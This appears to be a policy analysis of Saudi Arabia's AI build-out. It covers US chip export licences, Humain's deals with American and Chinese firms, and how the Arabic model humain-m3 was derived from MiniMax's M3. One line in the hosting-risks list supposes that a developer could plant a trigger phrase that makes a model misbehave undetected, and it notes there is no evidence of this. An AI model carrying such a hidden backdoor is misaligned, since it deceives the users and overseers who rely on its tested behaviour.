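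The Megaspeed case shows how long enforcement can take even after inspectors visit. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and its agents checked the company's sites with Singapore police in June 2025, ABC News reported. The department did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List until November 2026, when it acted over concerns about diversion to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Being listed does not mean a company has been convicted of a crime.

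There is no public evidence that anyone has diverted restricted chips from Saudi Arabia to China, or that a Chinese company has remotely used such chips there in breach of a licence. This is only mildly reassuring, because Humain received its licence barely a year ago and its compliance reports are not public. Before November 2026, a Saudi operator could also have rented chips to a Chinese company without breaking any general US rule, so there may have been no violation to report.

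## Chinese clouds and models alongside American chips

Saudi Arabia buys its advanced AI chips from American companies, which also plan its largest data centres. For cloud services and AI models it uses suppliers from both countries, and Saudi funds have invested in both. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Layer | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AMD, Qualcomm and Groq: operating at Humain. Nvidia: first shipment delivered, more announced | None known at Humain |
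| Data centres | Amazon: under construction. xAI: announced | ByteDance, with Saudi operator Mobily: announced |
| Cloud services | Google and Oracle: operating. Amazon: under construction | Huawei and Alibaba: operating. Tencent: licensed. ByteDance: announced |
| Models | OpenAI's open-weight models: hosted by Humain. Reflection AI: partnership signed | MiniMax: research preview |
| Investment | Humain in xAI: completed | Aramco's Prosperity7 in Zhipu, PIF's Alat in Lenovo: completed |

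### American chips and data centres

Humain received its first shipment of Nvidia's latest chips around December 2025. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the delivery in a LinkedIn post quoted by MEXC and said his team would have the chips running by the new year. Humain also uses chips from Nvidia's American rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD agreed in May 2025 to a $10 billion collaboration covering 500 megawatts of computing. The first AMD systems went live at the end of August 2026. That same week, Qualcomm announced in *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads onto HUMAIN* (2026) that Adobe was moving AI work to Humain machines with Qualcomm chips.

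Much of the new capacity will serve American customers. Humain and Nvidia announced an 84-megawatt expansion in October 2026, and 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

In November 2025 Humain signed a deal for the largest single project, a 500-megawatt data centre with Nvidia chips that it would build for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as Fortune (2025) reported. Ten months later, xAI still described the site as planned. The kingdom's operating data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in July 2026, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister at LEAP East* (2026), so the xAI site would more than double the total.

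Amazon's cloud company, AWS, is building $5.3 billion worth of data centres. It has also agreed to run up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in a Riyadh "AI Zone" with Humain, Saudi Gazette reported. That is more than four times the number of chips in Humain's own licence. BIS does not normally publish licences, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has approved any of the GPUs for the AI Zone.

### Chinese clouds

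Alibaba Cloud entered the Saudi market in 2022 through the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, a joint venture in which the Saudi telecoms group stc took the majority stake. Huawei opened a cloud region, a group of linked data centres, in Riyadh in September 2023. Both were therefore serving Saudi customers before the kingdom came under the US chip licence requirement that November.

Two more Chinese companies expanded in September 2026 at LEAP, Riyadh's annual technology conference. BytePlus, the cloud services arm of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, said it would work with Mobily to build its first physical cloud in the Middle East. Tencent Cloud obtained a licence to serve government and financial clients, and has invested $150 million in the kingdom so far, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). No government or financial client has been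 named.

Storage, databases and websites do not need advanced AI chips, so a Chinese cloud can do a lot of business in Riyadh without them. Training or running large models without them is harder. By default, BIS refuses to license advanced chips for companies headquartered in China, and since November 2026 Mobily has needed a licence to give ByteDance large amounts of restricted computing power. BytePlus could use Chinese processors, weaker American ones or a small number of restricted chips, but it has not said which it will choose.

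Chinese cloud companies may be able to read any Saudi ministry files they host, and Chinese law can require them to help the state's intelligence services. This could expose Saudi data, which is a security concern for Riyadh, but it would not by itself give China controlled American technology.

### How MiniMax and Humain made humain-m3

Humain launched its Arabic language model, humain-m3, at LEAP on 3 September. Its developers built it by further training M3, an open-weight model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic text. MiniMax released M3 in June, publishing its trained parameters so that others could run and adapt it on their own machines. MiniMax says M3 has about 428 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed to train and run a large model.

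Accounts differ on who did that training. In an announcement published by GDN Online, Humain said it had commissioned the model and MiniMax had delivered it, and the title of the original press release from HUMAIN (2026) includes the words "Developed by MiniMax". However, *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型* by 王 (2026), written for the official account of MiniMax's home district in Shanghai, says Humain's own team adapted the model. Humain's version is more convincing, because a company set up to build Saudi AI skills had good reason to claim the work if it could.

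Humain reported an average score of 89.37% on seven public Arabic benchmarks, with the top score on five of them. *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists averages of 87.30% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A two-point lead on tests that Humain selected is weak evidence that its model is better at Arabic in general. The nine-point gain over the original M3 is more impressive, though some of it could come from test questions that appeared in the training text, a common problem with public benchmarks.

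Neither company has said where MiniMax trained the model or on whose chips. The job was small enough to fit in many places. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, it took about:

6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

That is roughly 70 times the compute used in the main training of AceGPT, the KAUST and Shenzhen model, but 1,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed could finish it in about four days.

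Where humain-m3 was trained matters because Humain's chip deal with Washington rules out training Chinese frontier models on its computers, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Humain calls humain-m3 a frontier model, and MiniMax, a Chinese company, delivered it. If MiniMax had trained it on Humain's Nvidia chips, Humain would have had to argue that the model was Saudi because a Saudi company commissioned it. Training it elsewhere would have avoided this problem, and nothing suggests that MiniMax used Humain's machines.

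Humain now offers the model through Humain Node, its platform for developers and businesses. The preview probably runs in Saudi Arabia, since Amin has said that Humain will offer Chinese open models from its data centres there. Humain has not said which chips it uses for the preview, but Nvidia's would work, since Nvidia has published instructions for running M3 on one server with eight of its GPUs. Humain planned to publish humain-m3's parameters in October, once safety training was complete, but there was no sign of a release by early December.

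### Hosting a Chinese model and renting chips to a Chinese company

When Humain hosts M3, it copies the model's finished parameters onto its own machines and uses them to answer its customers' questions. MiniMax does not need an account on those machines and gains no computing power from them, though it may earn fees and some publicity.

A Chinese company that rented the chips could train new models on them, which it can't do when Humain only hosts its existing models. This difference lets Humain offer Chinese models while telling Washington that it keeps Chinese developers off its chips.

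The distinction is less clear if the Chinese developer becomes a large customer of the hosting service. Developers often train new models on the output of existing ones, and producing that output takes a lot of computing power. Humain would have to check who was buying large volumes of output and why.

Hosting also leaves Riyadh with risks of its own:

- **Dependence.** M3's licence requires written permission from MiniMax for commercial use by companies with annual revenue above $20 million, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. Humain presumably has permission for a model it commissioned, but other large Saudi companies might have to ask Shanghai. MiniMax also decides whether to publish its next model at all.
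- **Content.** Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on political speech, and a model can keep the resulting habits after further training. A trillion tokens of Arabic text may weaken them without removing them.
- **Security.** A developer could train a model to misbehave only when it meets a particular phrase, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. There is no evidence that MiniMax did this. Running the model on Saudi machines does reduce a different risk, because customers' questions need not pass through China.

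MiniMax also learned from the work how to prepare a very large Arabic training set and what a government-backed customer wants. That experience will help it sell to other Arab states, but it is not American technology. It would come close to the leakage Washington fears only if MiniMax's staff had also learned to train on a large cluster of restricted chips.

### Saudi investment in Zhipu

Saudi money has also gone to Chinese AI developers. In May 2024, the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a venture fund of the state oil company Aramco, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models. The round valued Zhipu at about $3 billion, and Prosperity7 was a minority investor.

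In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying its AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected the claim. The listing restricts exports of American technology to Zhipu but does not bar a Saudi fund from owning its shares. The investment is also not evidence that Zhipu got access to chips in Saudi Arabia.

However, Washington could change MiniMax's standing as quickly as it changed that of Zhipu, another Saudi partner. If that happened, Humain could still run the copy of M3 it already has, but any joint project that gave MiniMax controlled American technology would need a licence. On the American side, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, a few months after agreeing to build what would be xAI's first data centre outside the United States.

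### Why Riyadh uses both

Chinese open-weight models have been good at Arabic for some time. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) tested models in December 2025 and found that Alibaba's Qwen3 scored highest among open-weight models. Of the four open-weight models in the top ten, three were Chinese and one was Meta's. Models built for Arabic did worse, though the researchers noted that these were older.

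Humain had already tried building its own. Its Arabic model, ALLAM 34B, continued SDAIA's earlier work.

Amin told Martin (2026) in *The 'Switzerland' of AI* that the project had taught his team how such models work, but had used only about 4,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands. Starting from M3 was much faster, and humain-m3 appeared three months after its base model.

Riyadh also worries about losing access to American models. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of its release, and customers abroad did not regain access until July, according to 华尔街见闻. When Martin asked about such cut-offs, Amin said open-weight models gave Humain an answer to "whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". A company that stores a model's parameters on its own machines can keep using the model whatever the supplier's government decides.

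Amin wants Humain to be "a Switzerland for open models", a marketplace that sells models from any country. Humain already hosts two of OpenAI's open-weight models on chips from the American company Groq, Zawya reported. It has partnered with Reflection AI, an American developer, and with France's Mistral, which valued their collaboration at hundreds of millions of euros. Humain is also building software to send each task to the most suitable model and chip, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform*.

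Chinese companies hope to be harder to replace than that. The 华尔街见闻 article describes governments as a new kind of customer for Chinese models. A government that changes its base model has to test, train and install everything again, so it is likely to stay, and the developer can charge for support. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), said China was starting to export technical standards as well as products.

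Investors were less excited. Dou reported in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* that MiniMax's shares rose as much as 11.3% the morning after the launch but closed up only 1.8%. The commercial argument is plausible for a government that builds many services on one model, but weaker for Humain, which is designing its platform so that customers can switch.

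Both views treat Saudi Arabia mainly as a market for others to win. *How Saudi Arabia Bent China to Its Technoscientific Ambitions* (Alsudairi, Hai and Alahmad, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment study, argued that the Saudi state's own goals shape its technology partnerships. It traced those goals to the 1970s and quoted concerns in a later development plan about the gap between the technology the kingdom used and what it could adapt or make. By that standard, humain-m3 is a mixed success. It gives Saudi developers a strong Arabic model, but if MiniMax did the training, Humain's engineers learned less than they did from building ALLAM.

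### Bargaining power and US licences

Working with China could help Riyadh bargain with Washington. *Imports and Influence* (Leber 2025), another Carnegie study, cites research on Saudi foreign policy commentators. They did not expect China to play a security role, but found that "raising the spectre of a possible Saudi dash to Beijing" helped win American concessions. That research concerned defence, but American supporters of chip sales make a similar argument when they warn that Huawei will fill any gap left by American suppliers.

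Leber also doubted that chip deals would pull the Gulf away from China. Chinese goods made up almost 80% of the Gulf states' imports of mobile base stations between 2018 and 2023, and their total imports from China have nearly tripled since 2008. Later events support his view. Humain got its licence in November 2025, and within a year Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax had expanded in the kingdom without any public penalty from Washington.

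Its American customers give Riyadh some further bargaining power. If Washington stopped new chip shipments, it would also hurt xAI, Amazon and the unnamed company waiting for 50 megawatts from Humain. Those companies have influence in Washington that Humain lacks.

The threat to turn to China is much less convincing for advanced chips, however. Humain has promised not to buy from Huawei, and its expansion plans rely on American hardware. It aims to build three gigawatts of data centres, which would cost $33–36 billion at Amin's figure of $11–12 million per megawatt. Lenders want customers signed up before they finance construction, and customers who want Nvidia chips will not sign up if Humain cannot get a licence for those chips.

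Washington has the final say over how fast Humain's advanced computing grows, but much less say over what else Riyadh buys. If it stopped issuing licences, the chips already in Saudi Arabia would keep running, and so would humain-m3. Humain has no comparable replacement for American chips, but if Washington made it choose between Chinese models and the next shipment of chips, it could replace M3 with ALLAM or with American or French models. Switching would take time and might reduce the quality of its Arabic.
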